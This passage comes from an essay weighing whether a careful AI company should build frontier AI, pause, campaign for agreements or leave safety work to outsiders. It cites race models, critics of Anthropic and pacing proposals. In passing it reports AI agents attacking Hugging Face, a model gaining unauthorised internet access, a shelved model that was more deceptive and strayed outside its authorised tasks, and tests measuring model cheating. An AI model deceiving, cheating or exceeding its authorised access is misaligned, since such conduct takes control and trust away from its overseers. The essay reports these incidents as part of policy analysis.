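and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Suppose μ is 1. If each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so that e is 1, two teams produce a 50% risk of disaster and three produce 67%. If e is only 0.5, two teams take no risk at all, but a third raises the risk to 33%.

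In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, more competitors and more hostility can both make the outcome worse, even though no team wants a disaster. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. But they gave all the teams the same values, so their result cannot rule out the builder's claim that one especially careful entrant does more good than harm. They also left out the possibility that a careful team might discover safety methods and share them. The model gives a reason to expect that another entrant adds some risk, but not an estimate of how much.

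The most direct recent charge that Anthropic has made the race worse comes from a former employee, Zarkesh (2026). In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, he writes that he joined in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter. He believes Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race" in three ways: it pushed the frontier itself, Chinese developers gained from distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and it pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. He also thinks Anthropic's hostile view of competitors and of China has made cooperation harder. In the race model, that amounts to raising e as well as n.

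Zarkesh credits Anthropic with useful alignment research and with real sacrifices, such as admitting outside evaluators and delaying its next large training run. He does not measure the acceleration or compare it with a world in which Anthropic never existed, so his letter is informed testimony rather than an estimate of a. Anthropic declined to comment, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026).

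His strongest point is that a company that justifies its speed by distrusting its rivals has an incentive to keep distrusting them, because a kinder view would make its own conduct harder to defend. Wanting to stay ahead can also make the careful firm less careful. In the calculation, if competition raised the firm's own risk from 10% to 14%, a race effect of 2 points would bring the risk of building to 19.6%, and building would lose nearly all of its advantage over standing aside.

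Anthropic tried early on to limit its effect on the AI race. *Core views on AI safety* says the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first kept it for research. But holding back a release may not be enough. A commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* sees about a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The restraint also did not last. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum charges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and that it later released models, such as Claude 3 Opus, that it described as doing so.

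The counterargument is that Anthropic has made its rivals safer, which would make *a* smaller and perhaps negative. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own first policy in September 2023. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The timing fits the claim but does not prove it, since the British government was also pressing the companies to publish safety policies that autumn. Still, the laws are the best evidence for the race to the top, because they bind companies that would never have copied Anthropic voluntarily.

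A company's example can also lower standards. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. If rivals copied the first policy because Anthropic was a respected leader, they may copy the retreat for the same reason.

If the careful firm made its rivals safer, that would also weaken the second premise. Suppose the race to the top worked so well that the rivals' risk fell from 20% to 12%, while the careful firm's stayed at 10%. Its entry would have done a great deal of good. But from then on, its chance of leading would reduce the risk by only 0.6 points, and a race effect of 0.9 points would outweigh that. Zarkesh describes a similar change in his own thinking: the more Anthropic's competitors came to share its concerns, the harder he found it to dismiss the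 possibility that his work was doing harm. A defender of Anthropic could answer that the rivals would slip back if it fell behind, but would then have to show that its place at the frontier keeps them careful.

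## The options the argument leaves out

The fourth premise of the builder's argument is that a careful company can only build frontier AI or stand aside. To pass Groarke's third test, the company would have to show that none of its other options is better. The main ones are agreeing with rivals to slow down, holding back particular systems, working on safety somewhere else, and building while campaigning for a halt.

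### Agreeing to slow down

The idea of an agreement is older than Anthropic. In 2017 Dario Amodei, then an employee of OpenAI, hired the lawyer Page Hedley to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to executives that a coalition of AI laboratories, eventually working with an international body like NATO, might prevent a catastrophic arms race. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* report in which Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded by repeatedly asking how the company could raise more money and win.

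Amodei returned to the idea nine years later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers must slow down because AI has begun to speed up the building of AI, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
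2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei admits that parts of the second are legally difficult without government support, and that the third depends on verifying what other countries do. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He argues that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk. If everyone slows down together, companies can gain that time without giving up their positions, which is impossible according to the builder's argument.

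Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay proposing a slowdown. That is some evidence against the claim that rivals would never join, although welcoming an essay commits them to nothing. Karpf objects that the industry should not be setting its own speed at all. Karpf also points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, which matters because a slowdown that keeps the companies in their present order benefits the leader most.

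OpenAI made a more specific offer on 30 November 2026. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

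Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

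Zarkesh, the former Anthropic researcher, called OpenAI's decision to publish its figures an olive branch, since companies guard such numbers closely and OpenAI couldn't be sure anyone would reciprocate. He also worried that Anthropic would find reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism, and that even Anthropic might struggle to separate those arguments from its commercial interests. Kaplan did raise objections, which partly supports this worry, but he also reciprocated, and Zarkesh himself concedes that this kind of measure is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do. Zarkesh adds that OpenAI may favour perplexity because it expects to do well by that measure.

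Governments have moved more cautiously. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. None of these measures is a speed limit on AI development, though a speed limit would be hard to enforce without disclosure and checks.

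The hardest problem is China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the United States should instead pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate as hard as it can. Lifland would have it resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

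Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take. If a year or two is enough, American companies might be able to do it before China catches up. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a purely American slowdown would probably fail.

Cheating is a problem even among American companies. Outside evaluators would make cheating harder, but Zarkesh expects ambiguities that the evaluators couldn't settle, so each company would still have to trust the others to respect the spirit of the agreement.

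A law would reduce the need for trust, and Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. A draft federal bill it had shown some congressional offices leaked in October 2026. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into policy language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that offering such a weak bill as late as September was a very bad sign. In November, Amodei went further and proposed a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

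### Holding back while staying in business

A company can hold back a particular system without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without live internet access.

In the same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to poor results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and that model recorded the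 lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI had therefore stopped work for eleven days and given up a flagship release, and it remained a frontier AI developer.

Such delays may gain very little time. Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate the effect of two steps by Anthropic. The first was to delay a large training run by six weeks. Because other research continued in the meantime, the median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The second was a trial of a 14-day waiting period before using a new model for AI research. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law would delay it by about two months. All these estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest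 that a short pause is useful mainly for fixing a known fault, as OpenAI did, or for practising for a longer pause.

The replacement claim also applies to a longer pause by one company. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticises the view that a careful company must stop alone and raise awareness, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. Alexander would work hardest for a global pause. As a fallback, he would have the careful companies stay ahead for as long as they can, then pause together for about as long as their joint lead over the next developer. They would use the pause for safety research with AI systems just short of superintelligence, and release a superintelligence just before the others catch up. A company that stops now would have no lead to use for this research.

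Irving (2026) answers in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could pause on the condition that others follow. It would halt its frontier training runs, invite rivals to join, and move staff to safety research and existing products instead of laying them off. If the others kept going, it would resume. The company would risk losing only the time it spent paused, not its whole future. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating one definition for every company.

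This is the clearest counterexample to the fourth premise, because a company can start a conditional pause tomorrow. Its weak point is deciding when to end the pause. Irving notes that a promise to pause if others do requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. His own plan also requires someone to judge whether rivals have followed, and a company eager to resume could decide too soon that they haven't.

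Alexander's fallback also has a weakness, because the lead may be too short to be useful. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic, judging by its actions, is following much the same plan. In CA23's view, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It will then use up its lead on alignment research before gambling on a pivotal act, meaning a single step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month.

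The same essay concedes that lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and that this is one of very few plans anyone has laid out in full. If the risk of AI pursuing the wrong goals is negligible, it grants, the strategy might be the best one. It says Anthropic's models behave better in ordinary use than OpenAI's, though Gray Swan's figures on cheating suggest the opposite. It also accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 grants that people today are not very moral, which might give Anthropic a reason to gather power. These concessions support the second and third premises more than the fourth, because a company can be safer than its rivals, and make them safer, while passing over a better option.

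### Working on safety elsewhere

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit. Outside organisations already do some safety work. The evaluator METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for cheating.

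Many people outside the companies take the danger seriously. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

Anthropic's founding argument was that safety researchers need frontier models to work on. Embedded evaluators weaken that argument because they could study these models, and how companies train them, without working for the companies. But a company can end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary. Mowshowitz objected that even under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would probably see inside a laboratory only through an evaluator the laboratory had picked.

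Mass resignations would also leave fewer people inside to object or do safety research, and Alexander's fallback depends on strong safety teams at the leading companies. Bengio's advice is therefore better suited to someone whose work mainly makes models more capable than to someone who can stop a dangerous release. It is also advice for individuals, and a company could follow it only by giving up frontier development and becoming something like a research institute or an auditor.

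### Building while calling for a halt

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if one can build it more safely than the competition. He is confident only that anyone who takes on that responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything possible "to *change the circumstances*". On this view, building might be the lesser evil, but a builder must not treat the options as fixed.

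Soares thinks Amodei falls short of this. In September 2026 the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he really believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to an answer when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". In October 2023 he had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%; natezsharpe quotes this figure in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*. Amodei may have changed his mind, but a public that hears only the later answer has less reason to demand a halt. He had, to be fair, already published his call to slow down when Soares wrote, and he proposed a law eleven days later. But he wants only to slow the race, while Soares wants the builders to try to end it.

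The day before Soares posted his criticism, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI after warning that such AI could escape human control, and of weakening its safety pledges while using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort and that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says only that the nonprofit joined the coalition. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion.

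The statement ends by rejecting Anthropic's attempt "to amass power in the name of the greater good". This comes close to rejecting lesser-evil reasoning, and the signatories include several moral philosophers, among them Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton. But the statement doesn't compare the present world with one in which Anthropic stops, or say what the company should do instead. The signatories would have struggled to agree on that, since they include the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting AI to advance faster. The statement is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it doesn't show which alternative is better.

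Anthropic's best reply is that a company at the frontier has more influence. Amodei gives an example. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that being ahead makes this method more powerful but also speeds up the field, and that the method still works, though less well, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, focuses on that last point. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so encouraging others to match them while also encouraging them to race is a bad trade, especially if Anthropic could set its example from second place.

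### Adding campaigning to the calculation

In the earlier calculation, standing aside gave a 20% risk of catastrophe and building gave 18.4%, with a race effect of 2 points. Suppose now that a company can campaign for an agreement that would cut the risk to 5%. If g is the chance of getting the agreement and x is the risk without it, the overall risk is

5g + (1 − g)x

in percentage points. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones.

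| Course | Chance of agreement | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Stand aside quietly | 0% | 20% |
| Build without campaigning | 0% | 18.4% |
| Campaign without building | 20% | 17% |
| Build and campaign, if building doesn't affect the chance | 20% | 15.7% |
| Build and campaign, if building halves the chance | 10% | 17.1% |

Building beats standing aside, but campaigning without building beats building alone. Someone who considers only the first two rows will therefore choose the wrong course, which is the lesser-of-two-evils fallacy. Doing both is best if building doesn't change the chance of agreement, but slightly worse than campaigning without building if it halves that chance. The two options are equally good if the chance of agreement when doing both is about 10.4%. With a race effect of 5 points, building would have to raise the chance of agreement to about 23% for doing both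 to match campaigning without building.

The calculation favors campaigning because it assumes that there would be no agreement without this company's efforts, but campaigners can be replaced too. If other people's efforts already gave a 15% chance of an agreement and the company's campaign added only 5 points, building without campaigning would give a risk of 16.4%, compared with 17% for campaigning without building. This still assumes that building does no harm to the talks.

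So the answer depends heavily on whether building helps or hurts the chances of an agreement, and the evidence is mixed. A company that trains frontier models has something to offer in a negotiation because, unlike an outside campaigner, it can slow down and can publish figures like Kaplan's. But each new developer is another party whose consent an agreement needs, and Zarkesh complains that Anthropic has made cooperation harder. New shareholders may also expect growth. The case for building as a route to agreement is therefore stronger for a company already at the frontier than for one deciding whether to enter. It is also stronger if the company offers to slow down itself, rather than only saying it would like everyone to.

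### Earlier cases of restraint

People have held back dangerous technologies before. natezsharpe gives five examples: the treaties against biological weapons, nuclear tests in the atmosphere and nuclear weapons in space, the pause that biologists placed on some genetic experiments before their 1975 conference at Asilomar, and the widespread bans on human cloning. These examples disprove the general claim that somebody always builds whatever can be built, but each of these efforts had advantages that an effort to restrain AI lacks.

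The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, is the most encouraging case for a company considering pausing first, because the United States had already halted its offensive programme and this helped bring the treaty about. But the weapons had no commercial value, and armies had more effective ones. Verification was also weak, and the Soviet Union went on to run a large secret programme, Biopreparat. The ban on weapons in orbit was easier to enforce because other countries can detect an armed satellite fairly easily. Nobody can detect a training run in the same way, and the chips and methods that produce a dangerous model also produce useful ones.

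The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 reduced fallout, but the superpowers moved their tests underground and the arms race went on. A limit on perplexity could fail in a similar way if companies responded, as Kaplan fears, by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. Cloning was easier to give up than AI would be, because most people found it repugnant and its results would have taken many years to appear.

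natezsharpe, writing when frontier models were much weaker, did not think a general pause was feasible yet. The post recommends agreeing in advance on the warning signs that would justify one, so that countries and companies need not start arguing about it in the middle of an emergency. Amodei has since treated the Hugging Face attack as a warning of this kind, and urged every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them, but the companies had not agreed beforehand what they would do.
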